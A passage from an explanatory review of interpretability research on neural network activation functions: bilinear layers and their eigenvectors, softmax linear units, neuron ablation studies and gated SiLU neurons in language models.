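Sharkey explains the advantage of bilinear layers over ReLU layers by writing both as a linear map whose outputs are each multiplied by a factor. In a ReLU layer, the factors are the 1s and 0s of the activation pattern, which we only know after running the layer, so using them to explain the nonlinearity is circular. In a bilinear layer, the factors that multiply $Vx$ are the entries of $Wx$, which are linear in the input.

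As a result, features of the input interact only in pairs. If the input is a sum of three features, the output is a sum with one term for each feature paired with itself and one for each pair of different features, and we can study these terms one at a time. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Suppose three inputs are each 0 or 1. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ outputs 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This output equals the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which one bilinear layer can't compute exactly, whatever its width, but two layers in sequence can.

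Without biases, a bilinear layer also gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, because the two signs cancel. Biases remove this restriction:

$$(w\cdot x + b)(v\cdot x + c) = (w\cdot x)(v\cdot x) + c\,(w\cdot x) + b\,(v\cdot x) + bc.$$

The bias of each factor multiplies the other factor, which adds linear terms as well as a constant.

### Eigenvectors of digits

Sharkey's note contains no experiments. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST. They computed $Q$ for each class from the weights alone and displayed its eigenvectors as images.

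Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly match features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The eigenvectors for clothing pick out edges, such as the edges of the gap between trouser legs.

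Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reported in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) that an MNIST classifier of width 300 lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy when they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, or 100 patterns instead of 3,000. The strongest patterns were also stable across training runs. In the larger study, the top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

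Looking at single eigenvectors can still mislead. The strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most to pictures of a 4. A negative eigenvector that matches horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this response. Squaring can also mislead, because it gives an input that matches a pattern the same effect as one that matches its negative. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 covers strokes with one slant in its positive part and strokes with another slant in its negative part.

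Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, a public challenge from 2023 to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The method doesn't apply to the challenge's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring the match gives the same result for a picture and its negative.

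The eigenvectors can also reveal overfitting. In classifiers trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these weights to build a mask that changed only edge pixels active in less than 1 per cent of the images. Adding the mask to test images lowered accuracy more than adding a randomly rearranged version of it, which is good evidence that the network uses these edge patterns. They found this weakness without running the network on any image.

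### Eigenvectors in language models

Sharkey showed how to extend the analysis to a one-layer transformer. The MLP layer's input is the vector for the current token (a word or word fragment) plus what the attention heads add from earlier tokens. Because the layer is quadratic, its output splits into terms that pair the current token with itself, the current token with an earlier one, or two earlier tokens with each other.

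In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues read such terms off a small model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They looked for pairs of tokens that make a quotation mark more likely. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs combined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. They also computed eigenvectors for the word "swim", after subtracting the average for other verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to animals that live in water, and a negative one responded to rain, puddles and baths. The strongest positive eigenvector was less clear. It responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, perhaps because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

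In models with several layers, most layers' outputs have no obvious names. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. One can then compute $Q$ for each feature's output direction.

In a six-layer TinyStories model, they found a feature that becomes active after words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its matrix has two outstanding eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. As in the worked example, two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign amount to a product:

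$$\alpha\,(e_1\cdot x)^2 - \beta\,(e_2\cdot x)^2 = \big(\sqrt\alpha\,e_1\cdot x + \sqrt\beta\,e_2\cdot x\big)\big(\sqrt\alpha\,e_1\cdot x - \sqrt\beta\,e_2\cdot x\big).$$

One factor roughly measures negative sentiment and the other measures negation. Either one alone has little effect, but together they reverse the sentiment the model predicts next. No work discussed so far gives a clearer account of what a nonlinearity does in a language model. But Pearce and colleagues say they picked the example for its clarity, and when the feature is active, the two eigenvectors' output has a correlation of only 0.66 with its activation.

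They also tested how well a few eigenvectors reproduce features in general, using the TinyStories model and two models with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two, most features were above 0.75, which corresponds to explaining 56 per cent of the variance (0.75 squared). These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active, so they don't show how well the eigenvectors predict when it should be inactive.

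The figures also depend on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the mean correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two autoencoders with similar reconstruction errors can therefore differ greatly in how simple they make the layer's computation look. The method still relies on data in these models, because researchers have to train the autoencoder on recorded activations before they can analyse the weights.

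### What the missing activation function costs

A readable layer is of little practical use if models that use it predict text much worse. Sharkey cites a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ordinary ReLU and GELU layers, but slightly worse than gated layers with SiLU, in transformers of about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues measured the gap on TinyStories with models of about 30 million parameters. The table gives the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

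| Training budget | Bilinear | Gated, with ReLU | Gated, with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same data, the bilinear model has 1.6 per cent higher perplexity than the SiLU model, and the SiLU model reaches the bilinear model's loss in 6 per cent fewer passes. When the two are trained for the same time, the difference almost disappears because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

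In these gated models, training can therefore make up for most of what the activation function contributes. The bilinear layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies, so this result doesn't show that nonlinearity contributes little. It also doesn't show that the SiLU can simply be deleted from a trained model, because the weights have adapted to it.

Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model by removing the SiLU gradually. They used the function

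$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(t) = t\,s(\beta t),$$

which is SiLU at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid $s$ is always $\frac12$, so the function is $t/2$ and the layer is bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that received the same extra training but kept its SiLU, which corresponds to about 5 per cent higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking. This is a small cost for a model whose original training used 3 trillion tokens.

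However, the converted model's eigenvectors would describe the weights after conversion, and the original model may have computed things differently. Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss and do not analyse its eigenvectors.

### Several layers

A second bilinear layer takes products of products, so two layers compute a polynomial of degree 4, and $L$ layers compute one of degree $2^L$. The eigendecomposition for one layer still works in a network made only of bilinear layers, if one starts at the output and treats each eigenvector of a later layer as an output direction of the layer before. But each step back multiplies the number of eigenvectors by the layer width. With a width of 300, two layers have 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three would have 27 million.

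In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found that each digit usually had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive eigenvalue traced back to sharp strokes that only a 6 has, and the negative one to vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggest that this combination rejects near misses. A badly drawn 5, for example, may match the vague shapes, which counts against a 6, without matching the sharp strokes.

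In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) found a way to analyse several layers together without listing all the patterns. They trained a three-layer bilinear network of width 256 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Written out in full, this network would be a degree-8 polynomial in 256 variables, with about 500 trillion coefficients, so they kept the layers separate and worked with the vector that passes from each layer to the next. They first changed the vector's coordinates so that the weights before it no longer overlapped. Then they calculated how strongly each direction in the vector contributes to the network as a whole, and removed the weakest directions.

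They could discard about 70 per cent of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small loss. The four connections in the network each used between 2 and 13 dimensions, by a measure that gives little weight to weak directions. Analysing each layer's weights separately gave figures between 83 and 229. Many directions that look important within one layer evidently make no difference to the final output. The method is limited by the computation it needs, which grows with the fourth power of the width.

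In the same experiment, the first two layers were mostly linear. Every layer receives a constant 1 along with its inputs, and multiplying an input by this constant is a linear operation. Such products made up about 90 per cent of the size of the interaction matrices in the first two layers, so most of the multiplication between inputs happened in the third. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's main eigenvectors back through the first two as if those layers were linear, and the results looked like digits.

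The accuracies fit this picture.

| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches 23 per cent accuracy. One quadratic layer makes up most of the difference, and three more add less than three points. A likely reason is that house numbers can be light on a dark wall or dark on a light one. Reversing the contrast changes the sign of a linear score but leaves a squared score unchanged. The bilinear networks are 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth, although Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal.

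### Comparing whole networks

Bilinear networks also allow an exact comparison of two models. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of networks $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs from a standard normal distribution. For polynomials, one can calculate these averages from the weights, layer by layer, without sampling any inputs. The similarity is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. For example, $x_1x_2$ and its difference of squares have a similarity of 1, even though the neurons differ. If we keep only the first square, $\frac14(x_1+x_2)^2$, the similarity to $x_1x_2$ falls to 0.58.

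One test used an SVHN classifier trained to label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal images did not reveal the change, because those images never contain the diamond. The weight-based similarity detected the change and located it in the output for 9. Because this measure gives only one number per output, it could not have shown what triggers the new behaviour.

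They also followed a single bilinear layer as it learned modular addition. Accuracy on new pairs jumped to 100 per cent fairly early, but the similarity between successive versions of the layer showed that it was still reorganising. Its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

To apply the method to a transformer, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also have to replace the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, which makes attention a polynomial too. Their language test used a two-layer model. They argue that ordinary networks don't seem to permit a measure that is independent of data, unaffected by rearranging the neurons and quick to compute. The score also depends on the choice of normally distributed inputs. Most of these look like static, so a difference that matters for real images may have little effect on the score.

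A related method studies ordinary language models without retraining them. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each unit of an autoencoder multiplies two linear functions of a model's activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that groups of these units capture features that take several dimensions to describe, and that such features are common in current language models. However, the method describes the activations a layer produces, not how its activation function produced them. The field is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts three substantive works on interpretability that use tensors, the multi-way tables of numbers behind these methods, including the work on bilinear MLP layers.

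### Why ordinary activation functions single out neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on which directions count as neurons. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

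Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. This may seem surprising, because if each neuron stored one feature, ReLU could switch that feature off without affecting the others. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network has more useful features than neurons, so features share neurons.

Take three features and two neurons. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

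$$(1,\,0), \qquad (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Each neuron now helps represent more than one feature. If only the first feature is present, comparing the activations with the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer sets the negative values to zero and recovers 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which still identifies them. If all three are present, they cancel out. Sharing neurons therefore works as long as features rarely occur together.

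The example shows that ReLU can remove interference between features that share neurons in a trained network. Sharkey mentions this as a reason why activation functions help in practice. Squaring the three comparisons would give 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which reduces the interference but doesn't remove it.

### Neurons that compete

Softmax linear units, or SoLU, are meant to discourage sharing. GELU, approximately $x\,s(1.7x)$, scales each pre-activation by a multiplier that depends on that pre-activation alone. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

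$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The multipliers now add up to 1, so a neuron with a large pre-activation leaves less for the rest.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (2, 2, 2, −2) | (0.66, 0.66, 0.66, −0.01) |

The first and last input vectors both have length 4. SoLU keeps most of the first, which lies along one neuron, but shrinks the last, which is spread over four neurons, to a length of 1.15. A feature should therefore have a stronger effect if the network puts it on a single neuron.

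With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each did as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

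LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. It gives the first and last vectors in the table the same length again. More generally, LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, and the softmax denominator is the same for every neuron, so

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)\big) = \mathrm{LN}\big(x \odot e^{x}\big).$$

Because a LayerNorm follows, the rest of the network receives the same output as if each neuron applied the ordinary one-variable function $xe^x$. The softmax denominator changes only the activations that researchers see before the LayerNorm. The steep growth of $xe^x$ does affect the computation. Doubling a pre-activation from 2 to 4 multiplies the result by nearly 15, which still favours features concentrated on one neuron.

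### Rating the neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret by comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes. They drew 60 random neurons from each model. For each neuron, team members looked at about 20 passages of text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

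In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35 per cent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42 and 33 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 per model, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the effect weakened. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

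The softmax may not account for all of the improvement either, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two.

Some neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die", one for each of German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Another responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, the team could check its interpretation of a neuron against the neuron's outgoing weights. For example, one neuron was active on base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, and its weights made more random-looking strings likely to follow. Before SoLU, the team had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model.

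### Features that may have been hidden

Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others. SoLU shrinks the activations of features spread over many neurons, and LayerNorm then enlarges them again for the next layer. Someone who looked only at the strong SoLU activations could miss features that the model depends on and still believe they understood every feature.

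To check this, one team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to represent "left" and "right", especially of body parts. Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, so his judgement may have been biased, but hidden features would produce this result. The loss of performance without LayerNorm also suggests hidden features, since a network that needs superposition should perform worse when it can't use it.

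Newer designs also try to keep features apart during training. Barez and colleagues list methods that enforce sparsity on a model's features, weights or attention. It is hard to judge from a rating like this one whether any such method has worked, because the passages on which a neuron is most active show only what activates it most strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with one clear meaning in those passages would usually have one at weaker activations too, but later experiments made them doubt it, particularly for models designed to have clear strong activations.

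## What one neuron contributes across the range of its activation

A neuron's strongest activations are its rarest, so a description based on them may cover little of what the neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much such descriptions cover in ResNet-50, a ReLU network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They treated each channel, or filter, as a neuron and averaged its activation over the whole image.

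### Effects by range of activation

Oikarinen and Weng set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on 50,000 images. They define the impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ as

$$I_k(x) = \frac12\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{correct}}}{\text{number of correct answers}} - \frac{\Delta_{\text{loss}}}{\text{total loss}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it. A positive impact means the channel helps.

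They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activates the channel and added up the impacts in that order, ignoring signs. Subtracting the cumulative total at the start of a range from the total at its end gives that range's share, averaged over all channels.

| Images, from strongest to weakest activation | Share of the channel's effect (%) | Effect per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
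| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Next 1.8% | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Next 8% | 21.2 | 2.7 |
| Next 40% | 46.0 | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 22.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the top 100 images contributes nearly eight times as much to the effect as an average image, but together they account for only 1.5 per cent of it. MILAN, an automatic method for describing neurons, uses only the top 15, which account for 0.26 per cent. The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top tenth of images accounts for 12 per cent of it in the first layer and 39 per cent in the last block.

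These shares depend on how one measures the effect. Because the sum ignores signs, a channel that slightly raises the loss on half the images and slightly lowers it on the other half has a large total effect, even if it is useless overall. The replacement value matters too. If a channel is off everywhere in an image, setting it to zero has no effect, but setting it to its average would. Neither choice seems likely to explain how 100 images could account for only 1.5 per cent.

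### A weighted sum of concepts

One channel in the last block, number 136, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A description based on its strongest activations misses the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by several concepts $c_i$, each with a weight $w_i$, and predict its activation as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains the concept. The description of channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled.

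The probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng fitted the weights on 70 per cent of the images, with a penalty that favours few concepts. They then used a search to add concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each raised the correlation with the real activation by at least 0.02 on another 10 per cent of the images. With SigLIP, descriptions of channels in the last block average 4.7 concepts.

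They tested the descriptions on the remaining 10,000 images. A second SigLIP model received only the names of the concepts and estimated how likely each was to be in each image. The weighted sum of these estimates was the predicted activation. One score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The other comes from replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. It is 1 if the loss on each image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the channel's average activation.

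| Description | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, from labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums are clearly better than the three earlier methods, which each give a single description, but they are still poor in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variance, and the replacement score is much closer to 0 than to 1. Part of the lead comes from using related models to write and test the descriptions. With a test model from another family, the correlation fell to 0.30, though this was still the best result. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the remaining gap exists because many neurons have no simple explanation. However, some MLP neurons in a vision transformer reached correlations above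 0.9.

A weighted sum also leaves out the interactions between concepts that the activation function makes possible. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(snow + dog − 1), where each concept is either present (1) or absent (0). It outputs 1 for a dog in the snow and 0 for everything else. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum plus a constant is 0.5 × snow + 0.5 × dog − 0.25. This explains two thirds of the variance, and the remaining third is nonlinear. For a dog on a beach, it predicts 0.25, but the neuron outputs 0.

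### Deleting neurons and discouraging selectivity

In earlier experiments on image classifiers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) tested whether neurons that are easy to describe matter more than others (*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*). They focused on selective neurons, such as "cat neurons", which are active only for pictures of cats. A common selectivity index takes a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracts its average for all other classes, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes.

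Morcos and Barrett deleted neurons one at a time and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. They found little relationship between this fall and a neuron's selectivity, so neurons that responded mainly to cats were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. When they deleted larger and larger groups, networks that classified new images well lost less performance than networks that had only memorised their training images.

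A selective neuron can seem unimportant when other neurons do the same job. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and the next layer computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. If both activations are 1, the result is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves it at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore make both look useless. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) deleted units singly and in pairs from a small MNIST classifier and found such redundancy. Some units mattered for most digits, others only for particular digits, and some not at all.

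Averaging over classes can hide a neuron's importance as well. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier cut accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, a loss of ten percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.03 points. In the scene classifier, more interpretable units were also more important for classification, contrary to what Morcos and Barrett found.

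How much the least selective neurons matter can differ between layers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed neurons from a ReLU network trained on clothing images. Removing the least selective neurons did less harm than removing random ones in the first hidden layer, but more harm in the second.

Meta AI (2020) changed the training instead of deleting neurons afterwards. It added a term for class selectivity to the training loss, with one adjustable number that set whether training encouraged or discouraged selective neurons, and how strongly. Discouraging selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while encouraging it made accuracy significantly worse. The less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

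A network can therefore classify well without many selective neurons. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has, because the penalty may have led training to a different solution. Only deleting neurons tests the network as ordinary training left it. Meta AI could not explain why ordinary training produces selective neurons if good performance doesn't require them.

Researchers have run the same kind of deletion experiment on recent language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looked for units that respond to grammar in seven model families, including Llama and Mistral. Setting the top 1 per cent to their average value on grammatical sentences lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 7.9 per cent. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8 per cent, so the chosen units were only slightly more important by this measure.

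### Neurons compared with other directions

Other directions in a layer's activations may be better to describe than individual neurons, but the evidence for image classifiers is mixed. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the coordinates of a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer contained the same information but had about 80 per cent fewer detectors for recognisable concepts. AlexNet's neurons therefore match such concepts much better than random directions do, as one would expect if ReLU gives individual neurons a special role.

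Single neurons need not be the most interpretable directions, though. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) grouped a layer's activations into clusters and found directions that scored higher for interpretability than single neurons. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, on the image classifier InceptionV1. They looked for seven properties they expected to find in its first layer, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and red. Sixteen principal components captured five of these properties, while the same number of components from a method that doesn't require perpendicular directions captured all seven.

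### The signs of a gated neuron

In current language models, even the idea of a neuron's strongest activation needs revising. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), gated layers with SiLU have become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, although the reasons for their success remain poorly understood. Each neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of the input, a gate $g$ and a value $v$, and its activation is

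$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot v.$$

At each position in the text, the neuron multiplies its outgoing weights by its activation, which can be positive or negative, and adds the result to the residual stream, the model's running vector for that position.

| Gate | SiLU(gate) | Value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |
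| −6 | −0.01 | −3 | 0.04 |

With a gate of 2, the activation has the same sign as the value. With a gate of −1, SiLU is slightly negative, so the activation and the value have opposite signs. The gate is nearly closed, but a value of −3 still gives an activation of 0.81. A gate of −6 is effectively closed. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so a negative gate can pass on at most 28 per cent of the value's magnitude, while a positive gate can multiply the value by an unlimited amount.

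A gated neuron can have a large positive activation on some texts and a large negative one on others, pushing the residual stream in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built GLUScope for this reason. The tool shows text examples for all four combinations of signs and how often each combination occurs.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero may not switch it off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried to switch off neurons associated with particular languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting them to 0 did not work, but setting them to −1 did. In Mistral-Nemo, the value that worked was −2.5.

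### What a gated neuron reads and writes

One can also compare a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights instead of collecting examples. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) treat the gate and value weights as two directions that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and the outgoing weights as the direction it writes. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, and count two directions as related if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

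| Class | Value and output | Gate and output | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same | related | adds more of the direction it reads |
| Conditional enrichment | same | unrelated | strengthens a direction if a separate condition holds |
| Depletion | opposite | related | reduces the direction it reads |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens a direction if a separate condition holds |
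| Proportional change | unrelated | related | adds or removes a direction in proportion to something else |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction it does not read |

Only the size of the cosine between the gate weights and the outgoing weights matters, because reversing the signs of both the value weights and the outgoing weights reverses the sign of this cosine without changing the neuron's effect.

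A conditional enrichment neuron might read and write the direction for the word "review", with a gate that measures how likely a verb is to come next. If "review" is present with strength 2 and the gate is also 2, the neuron adds 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, which raises the strength to 5.52. If the gate is −1 instead, the neuron adds −0.54, which lowers the strength to 1.46. The neuron strengthens the direction when its gate is open, as the name "enrichment" suggests, but weakens it when the gate is slightly negative.

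Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, a quarter of all neurons write a direction related to one they read. In layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80 per cent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have fewer related neurons, and many of them are depletion or proportional change neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between value and output is positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

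They suggest that early neurons add related facts to a concept, such as Dublin to Ireland, and that late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They had not tested this by deletion. The pattern also doesn't hold in older models without gates, such as GPT-2, where depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers.

The classification is least informative for its largest class, orthogonal output, which contains three quarters of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. This is partly an effect of the threshold, because a neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as orthogonal even though its output is clearly related to what it reads. Two random directions in a space of about 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Gerstner and Schütze find that many neurons in this class cluster around a cosine clearly above or below zero.

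The gate and value directions are close to perpendicular in most neurons, yet both often respond to the same concept. This is possible because perpendicular directions can both be similar to a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call responding to one concept in both directions double checking. They say it makes a neuron more precise than a single check would, because the activation is positive only if both checks are positive. With SiLU this isn't quite true, because two negative checks also give a positive activation, as in the fourth row of the table of signs.

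### Does the negative part of SiLU matter?

In one of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes the opposite of the direction for "again". In some contexts where "again" is plausible, such as after "once", the neuron's gate is slightly negative and its value is positive. Its activation is then negative, which reverses the sign of its output, so the neuron adds to the "again" direction instead of subtracting from it.

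A simplified version of this neuron makes the role of SiLU clear. Let $r$ be the strength of "again" in the residual stream, with gate $-r$ and value $r$. The neuron then adds

$$-\mathrm{SiLU}(-r)\cdot r = r^2\,s(-r)$$

to "again", where $s$ is the sigmoid. This amount is never negative. At $r = -2$ it is 3.52, which corrects a misplaced "minus again". At $r = 1$ it is 0.27, a small push in favour of a word that is already likely. At $r = 6$ it is only 0.09. A ReLU gate would add nothing for any positive $r$. (In the real neuron the gate and value directions are not exact opposites, so it can also reduce "again".)

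This is a single neuron, chosen because it looked interpretable. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested the negative part of the activation function on a larger scale. They replaced negative gates with zero in selected neurons and left positive gates alone:

$$g' = \max(g, 0).$$

Since SiLU(0) is 0, this removes exactly the dip below zero. The team selected the neurons whose gate values over real text were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give similar inputs very different gate values.

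Changing 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer in this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and changing 5 per cent doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Changing random neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from changing the selected 1 per cent, Kong and colleagues had to change between 20 and 50 per cent of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, depending on the model.

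The two changes raised perplexity equally but harmed different abilities. Changing the selected 1 per cent of neurons caused large losses on tests of whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, while changing the larger group left grammar mostly intact. In Llama, changing the larger group did more harm on eight other tests, covering science questions, common sense and similar skills. Errors rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons, although TruthfulQA went the other way.

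Kong and colleagues also examined the ten pairs of similar inputs that one such neuron separated most in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU without a gate. In eight pairs, both pre-activations were negative. With pre-activations of −0.5 and −3, for example, GELU outputs −0.15 and −0.004, while ReLU outputs 0 for both. The pairs mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the".

This is the most direct evidence so far that a detail of the activation function's shape matters in trained language models. It does not show that models need the dip to learn grammar, because these weights had adapted to SiLU. Kong and colleagues note that ReLU models must learn grammar by a different mechanism.

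### Neurons that work together

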